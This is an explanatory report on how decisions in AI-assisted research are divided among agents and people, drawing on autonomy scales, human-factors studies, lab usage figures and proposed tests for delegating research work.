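# Which decisions in AI-assisted research should stay with people

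## Tasks, decisions and authority in research done with AI

In AI-assisted research, AI software does part of the work that scientists, students and technicians used to do themselves. At first it did small, well-defined tasks such as finding papers, fixing code and polishing English, and much of its use is still like this. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) cites a survey at two German research organisations in which about half the researchers said they used AI mainly to speed up their work.

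The newer tools are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without an instruction for each one, using tools such as code and databases. An agent can search the literature, form a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment, run it, read the result and try again. Some, such as the AI Scientist, also prepare the manuscript. Anyone who runs a research group therefore has to settle which decisions in a project people should make and which an agent may make, a question that rarely came up before.

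### One project, from purpose to publication

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study that a team of its agents had carried out with very little help. The problem came from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of how much of its own research it hands to AI, describes how the scoring worked. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does alone. The ceiling was how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

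share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. If, for example, the floor were 60% of questions right and the ceiling were 80%, the human researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

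This wasn't an even contest. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had. The method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But the agents did design every experiment themselves, and a project like this one contains a good many decisions:

1. Why the organisation does safety research, and how much it will spend on it.
2. Which problem to work on.
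3. What counts as success, meaning the scoring rubric.
4. Which hypotheses to test, and with what experiments.
5. How to read each result, what to share with the other agents, and when to drop an approach.
6. Whether to believe the final number, and whether the method deserves a trial on larger models.
7. Whether to publish, with which caveats and under whose name.

People chose the problem and wrote the rubric, and the agents handled items 4 and 5. Anthropic calls direction-setting the only meaningful role a human played. That is a fair description of the experiments, but it leaves out the decisions at the start and end of the list. Anthropic, not the agents, decided that supervising strong models mattered and published the result with its caveats.

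### Doing the work, deciding, and answering for it

A task is a piece of research work, such as cleaning data or drafting a section, considered apart from who may accept its result. Authority is the right to turn a proposal into a decision that binds the project: to approve, redirect, stop or publish. Zheng and colleagues define it in much the same way and add that it attaches to particular actions. Someone may have the right to propose an experiment but not to start it, or to start it but not to stop it. Accountability is being the one who must explain and defend a decision, and who faces sanctions for it. (Zheng and colleagues use this last word more loosely, for the whole path of a contribution from proposal through examination to resolution.)

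Doing a task, having the authority to decide, and being accountable for the result are easy to confuse, because in a small lab without AI the same person often does all three. In a hypothetical hospital study of whether a drug shortens patients' stays, an agent cleans the records and proposes dropping forty patients whose discharge dates look wrong. A statistician glances at the list and accepts it. The agent did the task, the statistician had the authority, and the professor who signs the paper is accountable for it to the journal and the hospital. If most of the forty turn out to have died on the ward, the professor has to defend an exclusion that the agent proposed and the statistician approved.

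If the group gets tired of these lists and lets the agent apply its own exclusions, authority over those exclusions passes to the agent, while the task and the accountability stay where they were. The paper might look exactly the same.

An AI can also be given authority over work it didn't do. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. In a retrospective test, the company found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A reviewer like this has authority if it can block a change, but only a task if all it can do is comment. Calling an agent a "critic" or a "planner" doesn't show whether it has that authority.

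"We delegated the analysis" is an unhelpful sentence because it can mean giving an AI a task, authority over a decision, or both. A group that means to delegate only the task but gives the AI authority over the decision may not notice the problem until something goes wrong.

### Why keep a decision with people at all?

People give several reasons for leaving certain decisions to humans, and some of these reasons will stop applying sooner than others. This report sorts them into capability, accountability and legitimacy reasons, a working division that doesn't come from any of the works cited here.

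A capability reason for leaving a decision with people is that they currently make it better than AI does. In late 2025, for example, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude wrote worse code than their colleagues did, which was a good reason to have people write the important parts. By around the middle of 2026, Anthropic judged the two roughly equal and expected Claude to be ahead within the year. That judgment rests partly on staff opinion, and the staff didn't all agree. But if it is right, the reason disappeared in well under a year without anyone changing their principles.

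One reason to leave a decision with a person is that someone must answer for it. Suppose people publish a dangerous dosing error in one clinical paper out of a thousand, and an AI does so in one out of ten thousand. The AI is clearly better, but when it makes an error, the injured patients and the regulator still need to question someone who has something to lose. Making the model ten times better again would make such cases rarer, but there would still be no one to answer for them. A legislature could solve this by changing the law, for example to make the developer liable, but people would still be the ones held accountable.

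One reason to keep a decision with people is legitimacy, which depends on who made the decision and how, whatever its quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of agents, gives an example. It says that whether to press on towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, must depend partly on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". An AI might forecast those benefits and risks better than any parliament, but its verdict still wouldn't be a democratic choice, just as a very accurate opinion poll isn't an election.

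As models improve, capability becomes a weaker reason to keep a decision with people, while accountability and legitimacy still apply. A rule that rests on capability alone should therefore have a review date. Accountability and legitimacy don't always settle the question either, because keeping a decision with people takes time and sometimes lowers quality, and a body with the right to decide may also have the right to delegate some decisions.

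### The usual proposal: keep purpose, publication and taste

The most common answer is that people should decide the purpose of the research, which questions and experiments are worth the effort (a skill called research taste), and whether to publish, and should delegate the analysis to AI. Delegating the analysis normally means handing over both the task and much of the authority that goes with it.

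The laboratories describe themselves in roughly these terms. According to the September report, people at OpenAI choose what the research should focus on and which findings to follow up, and they make the final decision on whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) is an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. In it, Alex Davies, who co-leads the company's work in mathematics, says machines might make the discoveries while mathematicians understand the results and decide which questions come next.

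There is a decent case for leaving decisions about the purpose of research with people. Agents do best where someone else has fixed the goal and the test. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast; Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times in April 2026. Agents have also become very good at reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. There is no similar test for a choice of purpose, because nobody can rerun a charity's decision to work on malaria and check whether it gives the same answer.

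The split also matches much of what people already do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. However, Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that outside research groups, including ones at Stanford and Oxford, examined roughly 250,000 Claude conversations and found people delegating consequential tasks in more than half. This counts against the idea that people hand over small tasks and keep the big decisions, but doesn't refute it, since a person can delegate a consequential task and still decide whether to accept the result.

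However, usage figures show only what people do, and the split is a claim about what they should do. That claim would be stronger if agents' analytical mistakes turned out to be rare or easy to catch, and if people kept choosing better questions than the models even as the models improved. It also depends on groups being able to hand over analysis without handing over choices about what matters.

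This position would be weaker if AI taste proved as good as an expert's. Early measurements of AI judgement are already moving in that direction. Anthropic calls taste a human advantage only "for now", and suggests that AI may fail at it for a while and then get good at it, as happened with explaining jokes. The position would also be weaker if analysis proved to be full of decisions that someone should answer for, like the one about the forty missing patients.

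Anthropic counts choosing which problems matter, knowing when an approach is a dead end, and knowing which results to trust as parts of taste. But deciding which results to trust is a large part of analysis, so if people keep that decision, they delegate only the labour of analysis. The split also groups together decisions that people keep for different reasons. The argument for human taste is mostly about capability, while the arguments for human control of purpose and publication depend much more on legitimacy and accountability. A good enough model could weaken the first argument without affecting the others.

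### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this, and they measured different things.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to judge how much Claude did. People supervised the work, so "led" means that Claude carried the work forward, not that it had the final say.

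OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent took. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, and that success varied widely with the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. In September, OpenAI had used an AI classifier to judge success, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome, and it updated the method for the November comparison. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they have learned to give agents the tasks that agents are good at,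 the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

In September, OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from the institute Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This doesn't show that people still make the decisions, because the share was measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision such as "Drop this line of work" is only about five tokens, so deciding would make up a tiny share no matter who did it.

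Neither company's figure shows whether research as a whole goes faster, because having AI do more of the work helps only if the rest of the work can keep up. According to Google DeepMind, agents have made ideas and candidate solutions in the experimental sciences plentiful and fairly cheap, but testing them is still slow and expensive. In most disciplines, the gap between generating ideas and testing them is widening. Automated laboratories may help in time, but they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage, and they still have to wait for natural processes such as cell growth.

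Inside an AI company, too, AI could do a quarter of a laboratory's work without making it faster, if the hold-up is computing power or the people who check things. The closest thing to an outside view is from METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. By Globaia's summary, METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it, and that AI accounts for around 80% of the speed-up. Most of this comes from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

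These figures measure who did the work, how often it succeeded and how fast the models improved, but not who had authority. A laboratory could double any of them while people still approved every result, though it is unclear how much that approval would mean. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

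## What scales of autonomy measure and what they leave out

Engineers had to decide what to leave to machines long before there were research agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, listed ten ways of sharing a decision between a person and a computer. Each is a level of autonomy, a step on a scale of how much a system does without a person. Researchers have since proposed many more scales, including several for AI that does science.

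### Ten levels for one decision

In a later paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the ten levels roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
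6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts on its own and then has to tell the person.
8. It tells the person only if asked.
9. It tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

In the hospital study described earlier, an agent finds forty patients whose discharge dates look wrong. At level 4, the agent recommends dropping them, and the statistician has to do it. At level 5, the agent drops them if the statistician approves. At level 6, the agent drops them on Friday unless the statistician objects before then. At level 7, the agent drops them and then emails the statistician.

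The important change, between levels 5 and 7, is in who has the authority to decide. At level 5 the agent makes exclusions only if the statistician approves them. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the statistician objects in time, and by level 7 it has the authority to decide on exclusions itself. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the computer does to find options, and levels 7 to 10 differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale combines these differences into a single ranking, although a group could easily want an agent that acts alone on small matters and reports every detail.

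The ten levels also describe a single decision, but a research project has hundreds. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

### Four functions instead of one number

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. They give each function its own level, so a system's profile has four levels.

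Medicine has examples of all four. A monitor can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, software can combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, a program can recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump can deliver it. The level of automation can differ among the four. A hospital could fully automate the diagnosis and still have a doctor choose the treatment unaided, or it could let a program choose the treatment based on a doctor's diagnosis.

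This is the closest precursor to the proposal that AI should do the analysis and people should decide. Lecture slides on a NASA training site reduce the four functions to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?", which is almost the same split.

However, "analysis" in the four-function model means working out what the situation is. For researchers, it usually also includes fetching the records, cleaning them, choosing which cases to exclude, picking a statistical model and running the code. To a statistician, dropping the forty patients is part of the analysis, but in the four-function model it is a decision. A group that says "the AI analyses and we decide" may believe it has drawn the line where the engineers drew it, when it has also handed over much of the third function, deciding.

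### Is there a boundary between analysis and decision?

There is some evidence that something measurable happens at the line between the second and third functions. It comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, where researchers have tested the "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe it as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, because people have lost track of what is going on.

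In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors tested how the degree of automation affects people's performance, using a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked how well that order matched the order of people's performance. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average score was 0.51 when everything worked, so more automation generally helped, but it was −0.34 when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand. In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, the score was 0.68 when everything worked and −0.90 when the automation broke down.

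The −0.90 is much weaker evidence for a boundary than it seems. Only two of those six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, with scores of −0.82 and −1, and members of the same team had run both. The team also started looking for the boundary after seeing the overall results. Because the scores compare rankings, a −1 means that people with more automation coped worse, but not how much worse. Most of the 18 experiments used students, not professionals.

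The suggested explanation is plausible. People have to keep track of the situation when they choose actions themselves, but not when they watch a machine choose. If this is right, a statistician who works out what to exclude will know the data better than one who approves a list of exclusions. However, the meta-analysis didn't find a safe middle level of automation. Each step up seemed to bring some benefit and some risk.

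*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with a simulated flying task in which the computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to pilots based only on these performance results. Most people would give a moral reason for that rule. Basing it on performance makes it more fragile, since a better computer could reverse the result.

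The main evidence against the lumberjack effect comes from a nuclear power plant simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. Crews with more automation were more aware of the state of the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts they would be less aware. They also didn't show the predicted decline in coping with faults.

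Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant, not the computer system that was helping the crews. A system that helps people handle faults, and keeps working, might well make them better at it.
- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that automation left them more out of touch.
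- With eight crews in each test order, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of performance when everything was working, so it couldn't compare the two situations.

The first objection is the most serious, and it is hard to see how a defence of the study could fully answer it. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In an earlier exchange, they had given a more general reason for doubt, that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. If so, experiments on simple tasks won't reveal much about a power plant, however many are combined.

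The experiments in the meta-analysis provide little evidence about research groups. In those experiments the automation stopped, and people noticed. A research agent that goes wrong is more likely to keep going and produce a tidy table with a mistake in it, which makes delegation more dangerous than the experiments suggest. But operators have only minutes to react, while a statistician can rerun the whole study the next week, which makes delegation safer. The experiments support keeping people involved in choosing actions where they may have to take over, but they don't show that research has a natural boundary where analysis ends.

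Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, raised a deeper objection to dividing up work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that this fails because automation changes the work that is left. People adapt their skills and routines to the machine, so moving a function from one to the other also changes the rest of the work. They preferred to ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

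A statistician who cleans the forty patients' records by hand sees the odd discharge dates one at a time, and around the tenth may notice that the patients are dead. When an agent does the cleaning, the statistician formally makes the same decision about which records to exclude, but it is harder to make well from a list with a column headed "reason: invalid date".

Parasuraman and colleagues would probably not object to much of this, because they also warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing it. The disagreement is about whether dividing work into functions is still useful once everyone accepts that. The division is useful for describing who does what, but it doesn't show that a person who kept only the third function would be good at it.

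### Four scales for research agents

The newer scales are mostly about AI agents and return to a single number. They count very different things.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. They imagine an agent writing the same research report at each level, with the same model and tools. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for searches or summaries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the jobs and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback but may not be able to take over. An approver is contacted only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off, and an observer can read the logs and press the off switch. Because the same agent could run at any of these levels, they argue that developers choose how autonomous it is, and that a more capable model doesn't have to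 be more autonomous.

The user in this example is called an approver but does not approve which datasets the agent downloads and analyses. The agent decides that itself, then asks the user for passwords and for confirmation that a casual report in bullet points will do.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, measures how much people intervene in the scientific process on six levels, from 0 to 5. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, has five levels, from L0 to L4, that cover who controls, carries out, checks and is responsible for the work. Takahashi, in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, borrows from the levels for self-driving cars and defines seven levels by what a person still has to give the machine.

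The table lists what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | Feng and colleagues | King | *AutoResearch AI* | Takahashi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | Everything | The program itself |
| 1 | Operator: planning and decisions, with help on request | Defining the task, supplying inputs, interpreting the result | Organising the research and making every important judgement | What to search, and how to score an answer (the computer can do the search alone) |
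| 2 | Collaborator: a share of the planning and work, and the power to take over | Control of the programme, with repeated selection and approval | The agenda, checking, and accepting results | What to search, and how to score an answer (the search needs real experiments) |
| 3 | Consultant: feedback, preferences and general direction | The objective, the permitted actions and the limits | Supervision, and help when something goes wrong | The form of the model, how to build the starting model, and how to value new information |
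| 4 | Approver: removing obstacles and signing off important actions | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | Nothing routine, though institutions may still oversee and audit | The subject of study, and how to value new information |
| 5 | Observer: reading logs and an emergency off switch | No part in the discovery process | (no such level) | The purpose of the research |
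| 6 | (no such level) | (no such level) | (no such level) | Nothing |

A level on one scale means little on another. The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, gets very different ratings on two of them. Takahashi thinks it can count as level 4 within its narrow field, because it comes up with hypotheses in ordinary language and tests them without a person prescribing their form. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2, because people still have to judge whether its papers are valid, new and reproducible. Both ratings are reasonable, since Takahashi's is based on what people specify beforehand and the other on who judges the results.

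This difference matters to anyone reading a company's claims. A company that says its system "has reached level 4" could mean that nobody told the system what kind of hypothesis to form, or that nobody needs to check its results. A system can meet the first description and still be far from meeting the second. *AutoResearch AI* says that a longer chain of automated steps isn't enough to move a system from L2 to L3. The system has to be able to choose between lines of work, and drop the bad ones, without a person routinely checking.

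The order of Takahashi's column may also surprise people who think research starts with choosing a question. A person gives up the purpose of the research last, after the form of the hypotheses and the method of valuing information. This fits the common view that purpose should stay with people, but Takahashi is predicting what machines will find difficult rather than arguing for what people should keep.

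None of these scales measures how good a system is. King wants people to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability, the importance of the discoveries and the risk if something goes wrong. King gives the example of a level 3 system that makes an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work. An AI that picks its own research topics would be at level 5 even if it picked badly.

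Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in practice. Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent by first letting it work alone, then gradually adding human help until it passes. The amount of help it needs determines its level. But one agent could fail alone because it isn't good enough, and another because its developers built it to stop and ask before every important step. Both could end up at the same level, even though only the first needs a better model.

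### One study, scored twice

A single number for autonomy would not show how decisions in the hospital study are divided. Suppose that in the spring an agent collects the patient records, compares lengths of stay and proposes exclusions, and the statistician approves or refuses each one. The professor has already chosen the drug and the outcome to measure, and will later decide whether to publish.

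This is level 2 on King's scale, because the agent joins several tasks but people control the programme and step in repeatedly. It is also L2 in *AutoResearch AI*, since the agent does much of the work and people check and accept it.

In the summer the agent starts applying its own exclusions and sends a list of them afterwards. The study is still level 2 on King's scale, because people still set the direction and review the draft. It is also still L2 in *AutoResearch AI*, so neither rating reflects the change.

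Scoring each function on the ten-level scale gives a different result. The wording of the levels fits decisions best, so the scores for the other three functions are approximate.

| Function | Spring | Level | Summer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent collects the records and reports what it collected | 7 | No change | 7 |
| Analysing it | The agent compares lengths of stay, marks odd dates and reports | 7 | No change | 7 |
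| Selecting a decision | The agent proposes exclusions and the statistician approves or refuses | 5 | The agent chooses the exclusions and then sends a list | 7 |
| Carrying it out | The agent removes the patients, reruns the comparison and reports | 7 | No change | 7 |

The third row shows that authority over exclusions has passed from the statistician to the agent. Averaging the four scores would nearly hide this change again, since the average rises only from 6.5 to 7.

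Even four scores aren't enough, because "selecting a decision" covers many decisions. The professor chose the drug and the outcome without help, so those choices are at level 1, and so is the decision to publish. The exclusions are at level 7. If the agent also recommends a statistical model and the statistician fits it, that choice is at level 4. It makes more sense to list the decisions that could change the conclusion and give each one its own level. For this study, the list might have six or seven lines and would take an afternoon to write.

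The list would still leave out what is at stake, because decisions at the same level can have different consequences. An agent at level 7 saves everybody some time if the forty discharge dates are typing errors, but it removes deaths from a drug study if the forty patients died on the ward.

### More automation without less control

On all of these scales, the higher a system ranks, the less the person has to do or decide. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks this is a mistake that nudges designers towards full automation as the goal. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that a good design can often have plenty of both.

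A phone camera combines high automation with high human control. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, but the photographer chooses what to photograph and when, and can change the settings or delete the result. Other combinations suit some devices better. An airbag has high automation and no human control because nobody could press a button in time. A piano has high human control and no automation, which is how pianists prefer it.

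In the hospital study, an agent could run the comparison overnight under two hundred different exclusion rules, then show the statistician how the result changes and which patients each rule removes. By hand, the statistician might have managed three rules. The agent's help makes it much easier to see that the drug looks good only under one rule, which removes nearly all the patients who died. The agent does far more work than before, and the statistician has more control over the conclusion.

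On the ten-level scale, this agent would score 2 or 3 for selecting a decision, because it only offers options. An agent that deleted forty rows without asking would score 7 or more, even though it had done very little work. So the scale shows fairly well who has authority over a decision, but it is a poor measure of how much of the work is automated.

Shneiderman claims that high automation and high control can go together, but it doesn't follow that they usually will. The two hundred comparisons give the statistician control only if the statistician looks at them. Even then, people tend to accept a machine's suggestions with too little checking, a habit known as automation bias, so they may never object even when the design gives them every opportunity to.

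### Why a scale can't say who should decide

A scale is useful for describing how a group works with its agent. The group can use it to record what the agent may do and to compare this year's project with last year's. Probably the best reason to use one is that it can help the group notice changes nobody discussed, such as exclusions going from level 5 to level 7.

Scales of autonomy describe who decides, but they don't give a reason for preferring one person or machine over another. *To automate or not to automate*, an article on the human factors of automation, makes a similar criticism of the older scales, which it says were mostly descriptive and didn't explain how or why to give a particular task to a person or a machine.

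Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to guide that choice, but the levels alone couldn't do it, so they added tests. They advise designers to look first at how a given level affects the people who work with the system, including their workload and their grasp of the situation. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a bad decision would be. These tests are sensible, but nearly all of them concern how well things turn out, so they mostly supply capability reasons. They don't cover who must answer for a decision or whose decision it is to make.

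People can also agree on a system's level of autonomy and still disagree about whether a higher level would be better. Takahashi treats a scientific AI as a labour-saving device, which becomes more valuable as people have to give it fewer and less direct instructions. On that assumption, a higher level is better almost by definition. *AutoResearch AI* says its levels don't rank what is desirable, and Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy doesn't simply make an agent better.

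Takahashi's paper also has an example of how little the level may matter. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for blood infections. It was right about 65% of the time, which was better than doctors who didn't specialize in bacterial infections but worse than specialists, who were right 80% of the time. It could have been useful in the many hospitals without a specialist on hand. MYCIN only gave advice, and it is at level 1 on Takahashi's scale. It still never went into ordinary use, according to Takahashi, because an AI couldn't take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis.

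## Tests for whether a research decision may be delegated

Several papers go beyond the scales of autonomy and try to specify which decisions AI may take over. They agree more on which decisions can be delegated than on why.

### A test that assumes AI is the better researcher

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) contains the fullest attempt at a test for delegation. It describes an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but doesn't explain its answers. The oracle could supply a vaccine against a new virus, but nobody would know why the vaccine worked, nobody could continue the research if the oracle disappeared, and people would still have to decide what to ask it.

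They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, collectively and lastingly, in the service of human ends. From this they derive a test with two parts:

- Human understanding: a task may go to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and keeps the skills to do so in future.
- Human direction: accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

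Understanding here means being able to explain a claim and the methods behind it, to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary, and to keep doing this kind of work without depending on a particular AI system. In the hospital study, someone must be able to explain why the group dropped forty patients, someone must be able to show that dropping them was a mistake, and next year's students must still know how to clean a set of records. The scientific community needs all three abilities, though not every scientist needs all of them.

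The direction of research belongs to two groups of people. Institutions and the communities that research affects have authority over its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations, and answer to other scientists for them. Some choices of method are also choices about values, and the two groups may have to make those choices together.

The direction part restricts only who has the authority to decide, so an AI may do any amount of work towards a decision as long as a person makes it. The understanding part is stricter and can rule out delegating even a task, since people sometimes understand a result only because they did the work.

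Heidari and Mohseni assume throughout that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. If people should lead research even when AI is better at it, they should certainly lead it when AI is worse. The assumption covers only competence, so an AI that satisfies it could still not share human aims.

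This sets aside the most familiar capability reason for keeping a decision with people, that they do the work better. Another capability reason remains. People who understand a subject can notice when the AI they rely on goes wrong, which matters as long as there is no independent way to confirm that the AI is reliable and has the right aims. The paper accepts that this reason would weaken if researchers solved the alignment problem and could verify the solution.

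The paper's other reasons don't depend on how good AI is. One is legitimacy, since a society governs itself only if its members decide together what to pursue. The paper gives the same reply to the objection that a perfect AI would know our values. Another is accountability, since current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and can't face sanctions as scientists can, although that could change with future systems.

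Finally, the paper holds that understanding is valuable in itself. This reason doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, but it is closest to legitimacy because it concerns who has the understanding rather than how good the answer is. A machine can produce a good answer without people gaining any understanding.

### What the test allows at each stage

Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to the research stages in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list many publishers use to record who did what.

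| Stage | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses, gives reasons and can reject suggestions; authors read the work their claims rest on |
| Methodology | Suggest methods and criticise the researchers' choice | Choosing the method, once they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits |
| Investigation | Work that isn't the main source of understanding in that field | Work that is; beginners work without AI until they are competent |
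| Validation | Most checks, including finding and fixing errors | Understanding the work and any fix that affects the results |
| Interpretation | Offer other readings, preferably after the authors have formed their own | The final judgement, with a named author answering for each conclusion |
| Writing | Expand and polish an argument the authors have worked out, and give feedback | The argument itself, and the ability to defend every claim |
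| Community evaluation | Check statistics, code and references openly; replicate results | A named reviewer judges the central argument; people write the criticism after publication |
| Supervision | Help beginners more as their competence grows | Teaching, and judging who is competent |

How much can be delegated varies most between fields when it comes to investigation, or carrying out the method. In a systematic review of a well-structured literature, understanding comes mainly from combining the findings, so an agent can do the searching and screening. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people in the study is the method, so handing the interviews to an AI would make it different research.

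AI may do more of the work in validation than in other parts of research, because confirming that a result reproduces doesn't in itself help anyone understand it. An agent can correct a mislabelled axis without consulting anyone. If it corrects an error that changes the result, the researchers need to know what went wrong so that they can defend the new result.

The strictest rules are for beginners. The paper cites an experiment in which learners who had AI help with a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging than those who didn't, and saved no significant time. This harm to learning would be a reason to restrict AI even if it never made a mistake.

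In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) suggest that scientists might decide not to fully automate some entry-level work, such as analysing qualitative data, because students learn to think critically by doing it. They admit that it is hard to justify protecting jobs from a machine that does them better.

Heidari and Mohseni treat most of their recommendations as defaults that a field can adapt, because prohibitions would be hard to enforce. Nobody can see, for example, whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI for one. The two rely where they can on things other people can check, such as whether the researcher can defend the work without AI when an examiner, grant panel or reviewer asks. Rules about when to use AI make more sense in supervised training, where a teacher can watch.

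Heidari wrote the paper's thesis, outline and first draft without AI. Claude then suggested the wording of the two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes, and drafted several later passages from points that Heidari and Mohseni supplied. This is consistent with their rules as long as they can defend every claim, because the test doesn't depend on who wrote the sentences.

It's also unclear exactly how much understanding is enough. A statistician who can say what would happen to the answer if one of a model's assumptions failed understands the model much better than one who can only list the assumptions. A group in a hurry will be tempted to accept the list as enough.

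### Two lists for authors

*AI and authorship*, a proposal by the epidemiologist Charles Branas and Bruce Levine of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, lists allowable and non-allowable uses of AI. The proposal, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2026, goes further than most journals' policies. The table below groups the uses by the part of the research they affect.

| Part of the research | Allowable for AI | Not allowable for AI |
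|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Generating hypotheses; searching, reviewing and synthesising the literature; finding gaps in it; analysing markets and patents | Initial concepts and ideas; defining the original objective; seeding research questions; judging feasibility, risk and usefulness to people |
| Methods | Supporting research design; developing protocols; selecting methods; creating algorithms; writing and debugging code; automating processes | |
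| Data | Collecting secondary data; validating, cleaning and organising data; analysing and visualising it; testing reproducibility | Collecting data from people in person; monitoring confidentiality; assessing the quality of data |
| Conclusions and ethics | | Formulating final conclusions; identifying all the limitations; recommending policies or actions; analysing bias and possible discrimination; analysing ethical risks and monitoring compliance |
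| Writing | Proofreading, editing, summarising, translating and reformatting; preparing press releases | Assessing the quality of writing |

The lists are easy to use unless two entries cover the same act. For example, they allow an agent to clean data but not to assess its quality. The hospital's agent does both when it decides that forty discharge dates look wrong.

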